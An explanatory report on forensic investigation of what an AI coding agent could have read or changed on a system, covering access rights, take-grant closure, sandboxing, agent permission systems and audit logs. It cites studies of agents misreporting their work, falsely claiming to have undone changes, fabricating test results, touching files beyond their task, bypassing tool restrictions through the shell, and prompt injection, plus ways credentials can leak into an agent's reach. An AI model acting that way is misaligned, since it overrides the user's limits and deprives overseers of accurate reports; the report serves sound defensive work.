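# Determining which parts of a system an AI agent could have touched

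## The question and the background it needs

An AI agent is a language model together with the program that carries out its tool calls. An agent working on a computer reads and writes files, runs commands and logs in to remote services, sometimes for days and mostly with nobody watching. Afterwards someone may have to work out which parts of the system it touched, for example because a file has vanished, or because a password may have leaked and somebody must decide which others to replace. This is similar to investigating a break-in, except that the agent had permission to be there and usually worked under the account of the person now asking. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, studied the traces that one personal assistant, OpenClaw, leaves on a Linux disk. They consider the central question in such a case to be how what the agent did compares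 with what its user asked for, knew about or intended.

An agent touches an object when it reads or changes that object, directly or through a process it started. Reading and changing need to be considered separately because a backup can restore a changed file, but nothing can undo the reading of a password.

### A coding agent on a developer's machine

This report uses one invented example throughout. A coding agent runs for 48 hours on a Linux virtual machine, under a developer's account. It works on one repository, a folder of source code with the history of its changes. It can use a package cache, a store of downloaded software libraries that it shares with other agents. It also holds a cloud token, a string that works like a password and lets it write to two storage buckets at a cloud provider. A build service runs whatever anyone commits to the repository. Meanwhile, the developer keeps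 editing the same repository.

When the agent runs the project's tests, Linux starts a process, or running program, which may start others. Each process gets its own number when it is created, according to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)*. It also has user and group numbers, and according to Arch Linux's *credentials(7)*, the kernel, the core of the operating system, uses the "effective" ones to decide what the process may access. This is a problem in the example because the developer's text editor and the agent's test run have the same user number, so the kernel's permission check treats them alike.

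To open a file, a process must make a request to the kernel, called a system call. System calls include *open*, *read* and *write* for files, *connect* for reaching another computer, *fork* for creating a process and *execve* for running a program. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposal for an operating system built around agents, describes these calls as neutral in isolation. For example, compiling a program and stealing a key both use *open* and *read*.

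A tool call, one level above a system call, is a request in the model's output that the agent program carries out. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, distinguish built-in tools, such as one that edits a named file, from the shell tool, which runs any command. The agent program performs a built-in edit itself and has the file's path. For a shell command, it starts a process and gets back whatever text the process prints. A single tool call that runs the tests can lead to thousands of system calls in dozens of processes, and the transcript (the agent program's own record of model outputs, tool calls and results) may not mention any of them. *AgentSight* (2025), which presents a monitoring tool for agents, explains that software that traces the agent program misses what outside processes do, while software that records system calls lacks the context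 to tell a harmless task from a malicious one.

Many agents also start sub-agents, helpers that each handle one piece of the task. Gruber and Hilgert note that OpenClaw's sub-agents work under the main agent's authority. A sub-agent in the example would likewise be able to use the developer's account and the cloud token.

### Four questions

People who ask what an agent "had access to" or "got into" may be asking any of four questions: what it could have touched, what the records list it as touching, what was different afterwards, or what its output later influenced.

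The agent's access rights determine what it could have touched, so an investigator could list those parts of the system before the agent has done anything. Logs made during the run show what the agent did, as far as they cover it. Comparing the state of the machine before and after the run shows what changed, regardless of the cause. The agent influences an object when something other than the agent and its processes alters that object using data or code the agent produced. A file that the agent edits itself is therefore touched, not influenced. Influence can continue long after the agent has stopped, for instance when another agent installs a library that the first agent wrote to a shared cache a week earlier.

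Suppose that nobody kept any record except the transcript. Five objects from the example then come out like this:

| Object (invented) | Could the agent have touched it? | Does the transcript list it? | Does it differ afterwards? | Did something else alter it, using the agent's output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source file that the agent changed with its editing tool | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Private key in the home directory, read by an installation script that the agent ran | yes | no | no | no |
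| Second storage bucket, which the agent never used | yes | no | no | no |
| Settings file that the developer changed | yes | no | yes | no |
| Program that the build service compiled from the agent's commit | no | no | yes | yes |

The private key and the unused bucket have the same entries in every column, although the agent touched only the key. An investigator with only this evidence has to treat them alike. A before-and-after comparison would miss the key, because reading a file doesn't change its contents, and it would show a change to the settings file that the developer made. The agent had no permission to write the compiled program, but the build service wrote it using the agent's code.

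### A bound on what the agent touched

A little set notation makes the reasoning exact. Let A be the outer limit: every object the agent could have touched, given all the rights it held or could obtain. Let O be the objects that the records list as touched, and U the objects for which the record is missing or untrusted. Write T for the set that the agent really did touch, which nobody observes directly. If access enforcement held and the records are true, then

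O ⊆ T ⊆ O ∪ (A ∩ U).

To see why, consider any object the agent touched. If the records list it, it is in O. If they do not, its record must be missing or untrustworthy, because a sound record would have listed the touch, so the object is in U. It is also in A, because enforcement held and the agent could reach only objects in A. The left-hand part, O ⊆ T, restates that the records contain no false entries.

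In the table, the private key and the second bucket are both in A ∩ U, so the agent could have touched either. Better records would distinguish between them. A kernel log of file openings would move the key into O. If the cloud provider's access log covers all 48 hours and contains no request made with the token, it would remove the bucket from U and rule it out.

Each assumption can fail. Enforcement held only if no process got past a permission check and whoever drew up A overlooked no right. An agent that finds an administrator's password in a configuration file can obtain everything the password opens, so all of that belongs in A. It is also easy to base A on the wrong set of rules. In 77 of the misuse reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, restrictions on the built-in tools did not extend to shell commands, so an agent refused permission to read a file with the reading tool could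 print it with the ordinary command *cat*. An outer limit based on the tool's restrictions would have left that file out. Comparing O with A provides a partial check, because any object in O that lies outside A means that enforcement failed, someone computed A wrongly, or the record is false.

The records must be correct, and outside U they must have no gaps. But an agent running under the developer's account can rewrite any file that account can write, which may include the records. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw keeps its session transcripts in a hidden folder of the user's home directory, so the record itself is inside the outer limit. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents, separates records that a program has merely logged from records with some protection against later alteration. The descriptions of the monitoring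 systems it reviewed report no such protection. If the agent could have edited the only log, every object that log covers goes into U, and the upper limit grows back towards A. The lower limit also becomes less reliable, because O then rests on entries that someone could have forged.

An investigator listing the objects an agent touched can miss one it touched or include one it did not. While the assumptions hold, the upper limit O ∪ (A ∩ U) includes every touched object, but it may also include many untouched ones. The set O includes only touched objects but may omit many of them. Which error is worse depends on the object. Replacing a key that nobody read takes perhaps an hour, whereas leaving a stolen key valid could do far more harm. Wrongly suspecting a large shared cache is more disruptive, because clearing out every library in it stops the work of every agent that uses it.

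Reads and changes have separate bounds because the parts an agent could have read may differ from the parts it could have changed. The token in the example can write to the buckets but may not be able to read them. Neither bound covers influence. Even a complete record of the agent's own touches would not put the build service's compiled program into T.

### Why the agent's own account is not enough

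The easiest way to learn what an agent touched is to ask it, or to read the summary it writes when it finishes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much such summaries leave out in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026). They collected 5,851 sessions of real developers working with coding agents, of which 5,115 had both a final report and a log of tool calls. In those 5,115, they matched the report's claims to the logged actions and found that a report referred to 9.4% of the actions on average. In a second test, they gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the kinds of action behind it, such as reading, writing or running a command. Its lists scored 0.20 against the real logs, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

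Much of this gap comes from brevity. The median session had 59 actions and the median report four claims, and the paper acknowledges that a report of everything would be as long as the log. The method also credits each claim with at most one action, so "updated all twelve files" counts once, which lowers the measured share. The reason hardly matters for an inventory of touched objects, because a list that leaves out most of the actions cannot serve as O, let alone as an upper limit.

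The claims that the summaries do contain are often wrong. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports, sampled at random from the same collection of sessions, against the record of the work that preceded them. In 162 of them (37.24%), they found at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support. Most of the errors in their separate collection of disputed claims overstated success, and some of these concerned which objects the agent had touched. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the project's main repository instead of the contributor's own copy. Anyone relying on the report would have looked for the change in the wrong place. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) describe an agent that modified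 a configuration file although the developer had forbidden any modification of existing code. When challenged, the agent reported that it had undone the change and that a comparison showed no differences, but the modification was still there.

Sub-agents add another step where errors can occur. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's documentation for its model Opus 5, in which the company acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

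Wang and colleagues rank an agent's declarations as the weakest kind of provenance record, below what the surrounding software logs as it runs and what an analyst infers later. The tool calls in a transcript belong with the software's logs, since the agent program writes them down as they happen, and they are much better evidence than the closing summary. However, they record the command without showing everything it affected. An investigator can't fill the gaps by running the agent again with the same instructions because, as Gruber and Hilgert point out, identical inputs need not produce identical traces.

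### What 290 public reports of file misuse show

Zhong and colleagues compiled the most complete collection of cases in which agents damaged or leaked files, and also built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes back for review. They gathered 290 public reports from between February 2024 and March 2026: 205 from GitHub issue pages, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The reports concern 13 agent frameworks (the programs around the model), most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

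The researchers sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits in which someone demonstrated an attack, and 83 weaknesses without demonstrated impact. They analysed 100 reports by hand to write definitions for the labels. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. The impact figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits, so they mix actual harm to users with harm shown to be possible.

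In 42% of the reports the damage reached beyond the project folder, to system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets such as passwords and keys (13%). One agent corrupted and then deleted a settings file while installing an add-on, and the user lost the server configurations and access tokens stored in it. Zhong and colleagues attributed 65% of all damage to shell commands in an earlier version of their paper. They dropped that figure from the conference version, so it deserves less weight than the others, but both versions describe the mechanism behind it, which is that restrictions apply to the built-in tools and not to the shell. In the 152 cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, acknowledged the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, for example by making up test results.

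These cases show that the project folder can't safely be used in place of A, and that an agent not mentioning a file is no evidence that the file is intact.

The 290 reports cannot show how often any of this happens, because nobody knows how many sessions lay behind them. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Copilot in 28, which may reflect how many people use each, or where their users go to complain. People also write about harm that they have noticed and that made them angry. Where the user's awareness was known, 83% had noticed at once, but a collection of complaints would show roughly that figure whatever the true proportion. The 8% who never noticed were included through security researchers, mostly in cases where an attack had silently copied out credentials. The sample therefore probably misses unnoticed reads more than any other kind of touch.

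Studies that start from whole sessions report less severe harm than those that start from public reports. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what the agent had done. In 90.50% of these, the harm was wasted effort and lost trust rather than irreversible damage. Among the public reports with known recoverability, Zhong and colleagues count 40% with permanent loss. Al Hasan and Biswas, who also worked from GitHub complaints, rated 326 of their 547 confirmed failures high or critical. Differences in how cases were selected could alone produce such a gap. The session study also leaves out damage that no developer mentioned in the conversation, and the model that graded severity agreed with human experts on only 64% of a test sample.

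Benchmarks record the total number of cases, so they can give a failure rate, but their tasks are artificial. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that agents on file-management tasks modified unrelated files in up to 21.50% of cases, often while appearing to complete the job. That figure is the worst result among those tested, and the developer's 48-hour run in the example is much longer and messier than a benchmark task.

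## Setting the outer limit from what the agent was allowed to do

To find A, an investigator lists the rights the agent started with, adds every right it could have obtained by using them, and notes which objects all these rights cover. This method doesn't use logs of the run, so it works even if the agent deleted them, but it requires the machine's settings from during the run. An agent with the developer's account can change many of those settings, so it helps to have a copy from before the run.

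### The access matrix and capabilities

Most descriptions of access rights start from the access matrix, a table with a row for each subject (anything that acts, such as a user account or a process) and a column for each object. Each cell lists what the subject may do to the object. Most real systems store the table by column rather than whole, attaching to each file an access list of the accounts that may use it. Linux's ordinary file permissions are a very short access list, with one entry each for the file's owner, its group and everybody else. A system can also store the table by row, giving each subject a list of the objects it may use.

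Both versions contain the same cells, but Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that they lead to different systems. An access list has to name its subjects. Processes constantly appear and disappear, so a list that named them would be very hard to keep up to date. In practice the lists name accounts, and every process under an account gets the same row. In the example, A therefore starts out as everything the developer's account can read or write.

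The alternative is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names an object and grants rights over it. In 1966, Dennis and Van Horn described a system built on capabilities. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* shows the difference with two Unix commands that both copy a file. In *cp foo.txt bar.txt*, the copying program receives two names. It must be able to open any file the user might have named, so it needs all of the user's file access. In *cat < foo.txt > bar.txt*, the shell opens both files first and passes *cat* two file descriptors, which are numbers that stand for open files. The *cat* program could do this job with no other rights, but it still has the user's other rights because Linux gives them to every process the user starts.

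If a system used only capabilities, finding A would mean following references outward from the agent. A program could get a new reference only by creating an object or by receiving the reference over a connection it already had, so anything with no chain of references from the agent would be outside A. (Linux also uses the word "capabilities" for separate portions of the administrator's power, which is a different idea.)

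Rights can also change during the run. Miller and colleagues describe how to withdraw a capability. The owner hands over a reference to a small forwarding program instead of a direct reference, and later switches the forwarder off. Withdrawing a right doesn't shrink A for the time before the withdrawal. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, point out that revoking read access does not recall information already released. If A(t) is the limit at time t, the limit for the whole run is the union of A(t) over all 48 hours, so even a right that existed for only five minutes counts.

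### What a list of permissions leaves out

Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission from authority. A program's permissions are the actions it may take directly on an object. Its authority is every effect it can cause, directly or through other programs. If Alice has permission to read a file and sends Bob copies of it, Bob has authority to read the file even though he lacks permission.

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy describes how this difference led Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, to lose its billing records. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a system folder. The staff therefore gave it the right to write files in that folder, which also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had the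 right to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it held rights from two sources, the user and the system folder, and could not specify which to use when it opened a file. Under a capability system, the user would have had to pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and would have had none for the billing file. On the actual system, the user changed the billing file by running the compiler, even though a list of the user's own permissions would not have included that file.

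Linux has many programs like Hardy's compiler. Some run with the rights of the program file's owner, not those of the user who starts them. The best known is *sudo*, which runs commands as the administrator for users authorized in a settings file. Others are services that run all the time and accept requests. Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, has a service with administrator rights. Anyone who can send it ordinary commands can have it start a container with access to the machine's whole disk. If the developer's account can use Docker in this way, A is the entire machine, whatever the permissions on individual files.

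A list of credentials would also omit services that don't require any. Many agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 measurement of 7,973 remote MCP servers, 40.55% of which exposed their tools without authentication. Any unauthenticated server that the virtual machine can reach over the network belongs in A, even though nobody gave the agent permission to use it.

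A doesn't depend on who was directing the agent. A web page with hidden instructions may change what the agent does with its rights, but it adds nothing to A unless it also supplies a credential or a way past a permission check.

Working out authority exactly would require predicting what every program will do, so Miller and Shapiro suggest settling for a bound. The most cautious bound considers only who has permission to do what and who can communicate with whom, and assumes that every program might do anything its permissions allow. Each object is then either reliably ruled out or left as a possibility. An investigator who knows how some of the programs behave can rule out more objects. For example, if the compiler's code had checked the user's own rights before opening the output file, the billing records would have been safe. This tighter bound depends on that knowledge being correct,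 and a bug in the checking code would make it wrong.

### Deciding how far rights can spread

A right can lead to more rights, as when a readable file contains a password. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether a right can spread in this way. In their model, a fixed set of commands changes an access matrix. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or deletes rights or creates or destroys subjects and objects. A starting state is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands can put that right into a cell that did not already contain it.

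The proof builds a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, out of access rights. Each cell of the machine's tape is a subject that owns the next, which keeps the cells in order. A right that a subject holds over itself stands for the symbol in its cell. Another right marks the machine's position and current state, and each command carries out one move. The right for the machine's final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can decide for every machine whether that happens, so none can decide for every system whether a right leaks.

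This theorem does not rule out computing A for a particular machine. Harrison and colleagues state that safety may still be decidable for a particular situation, or for whole classes of systems. They give an algorithm for systems in which every command performs a single operation, though they admit that such systems are too restricted to be interesting. If no command can create anything, safety is decidable but probably takes exponential time to decide. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in Harrison and colleagues' paper, one in its argument about how hard the single-operation case is. The undecidability proof doesn't depend on that argument. Miller and Shapiro complain that people often misread the theorem as proof that safety is undecidable for every system, and they cite three protection systems for which researchers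 had shown it to be decidable.

The take-grant model is a well-known case with a fast answer. It represents a system as a graph, with programs and objects as points and rights as labelled arrows. Two rules spread existing rights:

- **Take:** if X has the *take* right over Y, X can acquire any right that Y has.
- **Grant:** if X has the *grant* right over Y, X can give Y any right that X has.

Two more rules let a program create new objects and give up rights. According to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 whose security could be decided in time proportional to its size. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) gives such an algorithm for take-grant systems. The algorithm is fast because it only has to check how points in the graph are connected. If every point is an active program,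 one program can obtain another's right over an object whenever a chain of take and grant arrows joins the two programs, whichever way each arrow points.

The direction of the right doesn't matter. Suppose the build service has the take right over the agent, but the agent has no right over the build service. The agent creates an empty folder, over which it has both take and grant. The build service takes the grant right over this folder from the agent and uses it to put one of its own rights into the folder. The agent then takes that right from the folder.

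Both programs had to cooperate for this to work. That is a reasonable assumption for a service that runs whatever anyone commits, since the agent can commit code that cooperates, but much less reasonable for the developer, who doesn't want to hand over other passwords. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) extended the analysis to rights that someone obtains without their owner's cooperation. An investigator who assumes full cooperation gets a larger A, which is safer than leaving out something the agent could have touched.

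*Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis, used the model to look for weaknesses in an existing computer system and concluded that the model can do this with the right extensions. One adjustment needed for agents is to account for tokens and passwords. Someone who sees a true capability can't copy it, but a token is a string of text that anyone who reads it can use. Permission to read a file that contains a token therefore works as a take right over everything the token opens.

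### The coding agent, step by step

Let R₀ be the set of rights that exist when the agent starts. At each round, add every right that a single take or grant step can produce:

Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ ∪ {rights obtainable from Rᵢ in one step}.

With a fixed list of programs, objects and kinds of right, only finitely many rights can be added, so the process eventually reaches a round that adds none and stops. The final set of rights is the closure. The objects the agent can read in the closure form the read limit, and those it can change form the change limit. To cover cases like the folder above, each program also starts with one empty object over which it has both take and grant rights.

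The example needs one more invented detail. Suppose the build service has a credential of its own, which can read both storage buckets and write to the store of compiled programs. The build service also writes a log, which the agent reads to see whether its code compiled. The important steps are then:

| Step (invented example) | Rule | Why it is possible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | take | The agent can read the file containing its cloud token | The agent can write to both buckets |
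| 2 | take | The build service can read its own credential | The build service can read both buckets and write compiled programs |
| 3 | grant | Code running in the build can print the credential to the log | The log now contains everything needed to use those rights |
| 4 | take | The agent can read the log | The agent can read both buckets and write compiled programs |

After step 1, the two buckets are in the change limit but not in the read limit, because the agent's token can only write. After step 4, they are in both, and the change limit also includes the compiled programs. If the buckets contain customer records, having them in the read limit could mean the company has to treat the incident as a possible leak.

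If the service keeps its credential away from the code it builds, for instance by having a separate program upload the finished result, step 3 is no longer possible. The closure then stops growing after step 2, and the agent's own rights remain as they were after step 1. The compiled program is outside A, as it was in the earlier table of five objects, although the agent's code still influences its contents. Hiding the credential's exact text in the log would not be enough, because the committed code could print it backwards.

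The package cache raises the same problem on a larger scale. Other agents install libraries from the cache and run them with their own permissions. If the first agent can replace a library there, its code can run with access to other agents' credentials. If that code can also send text anywhere the first agent can read, those credentials join the closure too. A cautious calculation that starts from one cloud token can easily include most of a company's systems. Investigators can narrow the result by ruling out arrows. For example, if every agent checks downloaded libraries against fingerprints stored where the first agent can't write, the first agent can't get its code to run by replacing a library.

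If it is unclear whether the build can access the credential, the arrow should stay in R₀ until somebody has checked. An extra arrow can only make the closure larger, so A still contains everything it should, whereas a missing arrow can leave out a whole branch of the graph.

### Enforcement that makes the limit small

The developer could have made A much smaller by running the agent in a sandbox, which removes some of a process's rights before it starts work. Zhong and colleagues compared sandboxing in six agent programs and found that only Codex and Cursor had it on by default. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot offered a sandbox that users had to turn on, and OpenCode had none. When a command failed inside the sandbox, Codex and Cursor asked the user whether to run it again outside. One such approval brings the rest of the developer's account back into A, so an investigator who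 relies on the sandbox also needs a record of the approvals.

Codex and Cursor used Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a process give up access to everything outside chosen folders. The process can't reverse this, and every process it starts afterwards inherits the restriction, so Landlock suits shell commands that start dozens of other programs. In the Linux versions released through 2025, Landlock could block reading, writing, creating and deleting files, but it couldn't stop a process from changing a file's permission settings, owner or timestamps if the account had the right to do so. The process could also still use files that were already open and contact local services through their socket files. If one of those services is Docker, a process confined to a single folder may still be able to reach the whole disk through it. Anyone computing A from Landlock rules should therefore compute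 it separately for each kind of operation.

Capsicum, part of the FreeBSD operating system, goes further and removes account-wide rights. Once a process enters Capsicum's capability mode, it can no longer open files by their global path or look up other processes by number. It can use only the file descriptors it holds, each of which can carry its own restrictions, such as read-only access. A process that starts with only a descriptor for the repository folder can reach the files inside that folder and nothing else on the disk, unless another process passes it more descriptors. WASI, the system interface for programs in the portable WebAssembly format, takes a similar approach. A WebAssembly program can't make system calls itself and can only call functions that the program running it provides. WASI's file functions work only within folders that the user has opened for the program in advance.

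With either system, an investigator can read A almost directly from the list of things handed to the program at the start. However, it is hard to get a coding agent to work there at all, because shells, compilers and package installers look for files by path all over the disk. Somebody has to adapt these tools or put a helper program between them and the system. That helper has its own rights, which makes it another possible confused deputy.

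The best evidence that a limit will hold comes from seL4, a small operating system kernel that controls access through capabilities. A machine-checked proof published in 2011 shows that seL4 enforces integrity. If the capabilities in the system match a stated policy, a program can change only what the policy lets it change, whatever it does, and it can't gain authority beyond the policy. An investigator wants to make nearly the same claim about A. The proof assumes that the hardware works as specified, that the start-up code and some low-level code are correct, and that no device writes to memory unchecked. It doesn't cover reads. A separate proof, published in 2013, covers information leaking from one program to another, except through timing.

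These proofs would be less useful for a coding agent than they might suggest. To use ordinary development tools, the agent would probably run in a complete Linux system inside a single seL4 compartment. The theorem would then limit what the agent could change outside that compartment, but would not help determine which files inside it the agent could have changed.

### Reading cloud policies

The cloud provider's written policies determine what the token can do there, and the virtual machine's kernel has no control over this. These policies are harder to read than file permissions. On Amazon's cloud, several policies may apply to one request, names can contain wildcards, and an explicit denial overrides any permission. Testing a few requests shows only whether those requests succeed.

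Amazon's engineers described a way around this in 2018 with a tool called Zelkova. It translates policies into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. An investigator could ask whether the token's policies allow any request other than a write to one of the two buckets. If the solver proves that no such request exists, the answer covers every request the formulas describe, including ones nobody thought to try. If one exists, the solver can produce an example.

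The result is about policies, so the investigator still has to look for chains of rights and for side effects. Permission to assume another role in Amazon's system acts as a take right over whatever that role can do, so the closure has to include that role's rights. A permitted write can also trigger a program that processes each new file in a bucket. That program has its own policy, so the token's policies don't show what it can do.

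### Permission systems built for agents

Since 2025, researchers have built permission systems specifically for agents. Some restrict the programs that carry out an agent's tool calls, and others restrict the calls themselves.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) restricts what MCP servers can access. A local MCP server normally runs with all of the user's rights. AgentBound gives each server a manifest listing the types of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. When the server starts, the user approves specific folders and web addresses, and a Docker container blocks everything else. These approved folders and addresses are a much better basis for the outer limit than the manifest alone, because "read files" could mean any file on the disk.

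The researchers used a language model to write manifests for 296 popular MCP servers. They sent 96 of these to the servers' developers, and 74% got no reply. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is rough because it is based on 17 acceptances and four rejections, with four more cases still under discussion. A comparison with manifests that two of the researchers wrote by hand for 48 servers is more informative. The two versions agreed on 787 of 816 yes-or-no entries (96.4%), though many of these were easy, such as the absence of a microphone. At least one entry differed for 20 of the 48 servers, and in most of these disagreements the model had left out a type of access that the human included. Such an omission makes the server fail rather than making A too small, because the container blocks whatever the manifest leaves out.

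The enforcement was tested with a server written to steal a private key. With no restrictions, the server read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it read the key but couldn't send it. With file access restricted too, it couldn't read the key. In the second case, the key would belong in the read limit even though nothing leaked directly, and an investigator would want to know whether the server had saved a copy for later.

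Bühler and colleagues also ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound blocked attacks that contacted a forbidden address or opened a forbidden file. It could not block attacks that used only approved access, such as a false tool description with instructions to send cryptocurrency payments to a different recipient. They made or checked the manifests for these tests by hand, so the results show what the container can do with a good manifest. AgentBound added less than a millisecond on average to each file or network operation, and up to about 400 milliseconds when a server started.

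AgentBound restricts MCP servers but not the agent program's own tools, so the shell in the example would keep all of the developer's rights. The container installs a server's software before it applies the network restrictions, so code that runs during installation could contact any address. The limit also holds only if Docker and the Linux kernel have no exploitable flaws.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call before it runs against a policy, which is a list of rules about tool names and their arguments. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to a user called alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more about the task.

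Progent uses an SMT solver to compare each new policy with the old one, much as Zelkova compares cloud policies. It applies the new policy automatically if the old policy already allowed every tool call that the new one allows. Any other change needs approval. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can therefore only stay the same or shrink, even if a malicious document has misled the model that writes the policies.

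Shi and colleagues tested this on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page to divert the agent. On the AgentDojo benchmark, which has tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without protection and 1.0% with Progent. On ASB, a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these runs, they used GPT-4o, now an old model, both as the agent and to write the policies. To imitate a careless user, they automatically approved every request for more rights. When a person reviewed the policies, the AgentDojo rate fell to zero.

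The careless setting still did well because the first policy provides most of the protection, bringing the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5% before any updates. But *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that updates based on hostile tool results may loosen the restrictions, and that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. The solver shows that a change adds rights, but someone still has to decide whether the agent should have them.

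The set of allowed calls is useful to an investigator, but it is not the same as A. A rule that allows reading the 20 most recent emails is easy to translate into objects, but a rule that allows the shell command *make test* is not, because that command runs whatever the project's files specify, including anything the agent has just written there. Wei and Xiong argue for describing an agent's authority by its effects: which data it may read, to whom it may disclose them, what it may change and how much it may spend. They note that permission to send email doesn't specify which email. Their model could produce an A in the right form, but it requires an accurate description of each tool's effects, which for *make test* would be about as hard to write as a list of everything the tests touch. They have not yet measured how the model performs in practice.

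### How well the limit holds over 48 hours

While the agent's rights stay fixed, A doesn't grow with the length of the run. The limit for 48 hours is the same as for the first minute, however many commands the agent has run. An investigator could reuse it for the next run with the same settings.

Rights often change during a long run because people approve requests. In the AgentDojo tests, 6% of Progent's policy updates were requests for more rights. At that rate, an agent that proposed 1,000 updates over two days would give someone about 60 requests to consider, and A would have to include everything they approved. People may not read 60 requests carefully. In 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the user had approved actions automatically or had grown tired of checking them.

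A longer run also gives the agent more opportunities to get past the enforcement. Suppose, for illustration, that in each hour there is an independent 0.1% chance that a process gets around a permission check. The chance of at least one failure over 48 hours is then 1 − 0.999⁴⁸, or about 4.7%. Nobody knows the real figure for a coding agent, and the hours aren't independent, since an agent that has found a way around a check may use it again. If such a gap existed, A was wrong from the start, but the error is more likely to matter the longer the agent works.

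The limit can still hold when the agent discovers credentials during the run, if the developer has found them first. Before the run, the developer can search every file the account can read for passwords, keys and tokens, and add each one to the graph with everything it opens. A then includes those objects whether or not the agent finds the credentials. The limit fails only for credentials that the search missed, such as a password in an old compressed backup or one that another program had in memory. If one turns up afterwards, the investigator can add it to the graph and recompute the closure. Any object this adds to A needs checking.

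The most common problem is that the limit is correct but too large to be useful. The agent in the example has full access to the developer's account, so A includes the home directory, the keys for other machines and any website where the browser is still logged in. Each of these gives access to more objects. A may rule out only other people's private files, cloud resources that the token can't access and system files that need an administrator's password.

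Running the agent under its own account, with access to the repository and a token for one bucket, would narrow the outer limit more than any later analysis could. The agent's own rights would no longer put the developer's private key and the second bucket in A, so nobody would have to search the logs for them unless another route, such as the build service, led back to them.

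## Recording what the agent's processes did and testing the record

When the outer limit covers a developer's whole account, an investigator needs a record of activity to narrow it. Where in the machine that record comes from determines how far the investigator can rely on it to move objects into O (recorded as touched) or out of U (record missing or untrusted).

### How one file write reaches the log

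Suppose that a test script run by the agent saves its results in a file called *results.txt*. This happens in five steps:

1. The script makes the system call *openat*, giving the file's path and the access it wants. The kernel finds the file, checks the account's permission, consults any security modules (kernel components that can refuse an operation) and returns a file descriptor, for example 3.
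2. The script passes its text to a library function, which may hold the text in the script's own memory until there is enough to write.
3. The library makes the system call *write*, giving descriptor 3, the text's location in memory and its length.
4. The kernel consults the security modules again, copies the text into its own memory and returns the number of bytes it accepted, or a negative number if the call failed. The text reaches the disk later.
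5. If something is recording these calls, it puts a record in a memory buffer. A separate program, the collector, reads the buffer and saves the record to a log file or sends it to another machine.

The *write* call contains the file descriptor, 3, but no file name. To find out which file the script changed, an investigator needs the record of the earlier *openat* call and of any call that copied the descriptor to a new number. If the recorder loses the *openat* record, the investigator may be unable to tell which file a series of writes went to.

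### Four places to record it

The agent's transcript has only the command and its printed output, so a failed write would appear in it only if the script printed an error. The agent program usually keeps a transcript already, so this record requires almost nothing extra. It is also the least direct record of what happened. Wong and Chen (2026) point out in *ExecWeave* that a shell command in a transcript does not prove that the corresponding process ever ran.

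The Linux audit system is part of the kernel and records the system calls that an administrator's rules select. According to the manual page *auditctl(8)*, the kernel fills in the details when a selected call begins and writes the record when the call ends, so the record includes the result. Red Hat's *Understanding Audit Log Files* explains an example in which an ordinary user tries to print a settings file that only the administrator may read. The audit system produces four records with the same time and serial number:

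- the system call, with its result and the process and user numbers
- the folder the process was working in
- the file's path, owner, permissions and inode number, which identifies the file within its filesystem
- the full command line

The first record contains *success=no* and *exit=-13*, the code for "permission denied". An investigator who overlooked those fields would put the file in O, although nobody had read it.

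Audit rules that watch particular files leave out *read* and *write* calls because these would overwhelm the log. Instead, the kernel checks what access a process requested when it opened the file. A process that successfully opened a file for writing could have changed it, but might have closed it without writing anything. Such a file should count as changed in the upper limit and stay out of O until there is better evidence.

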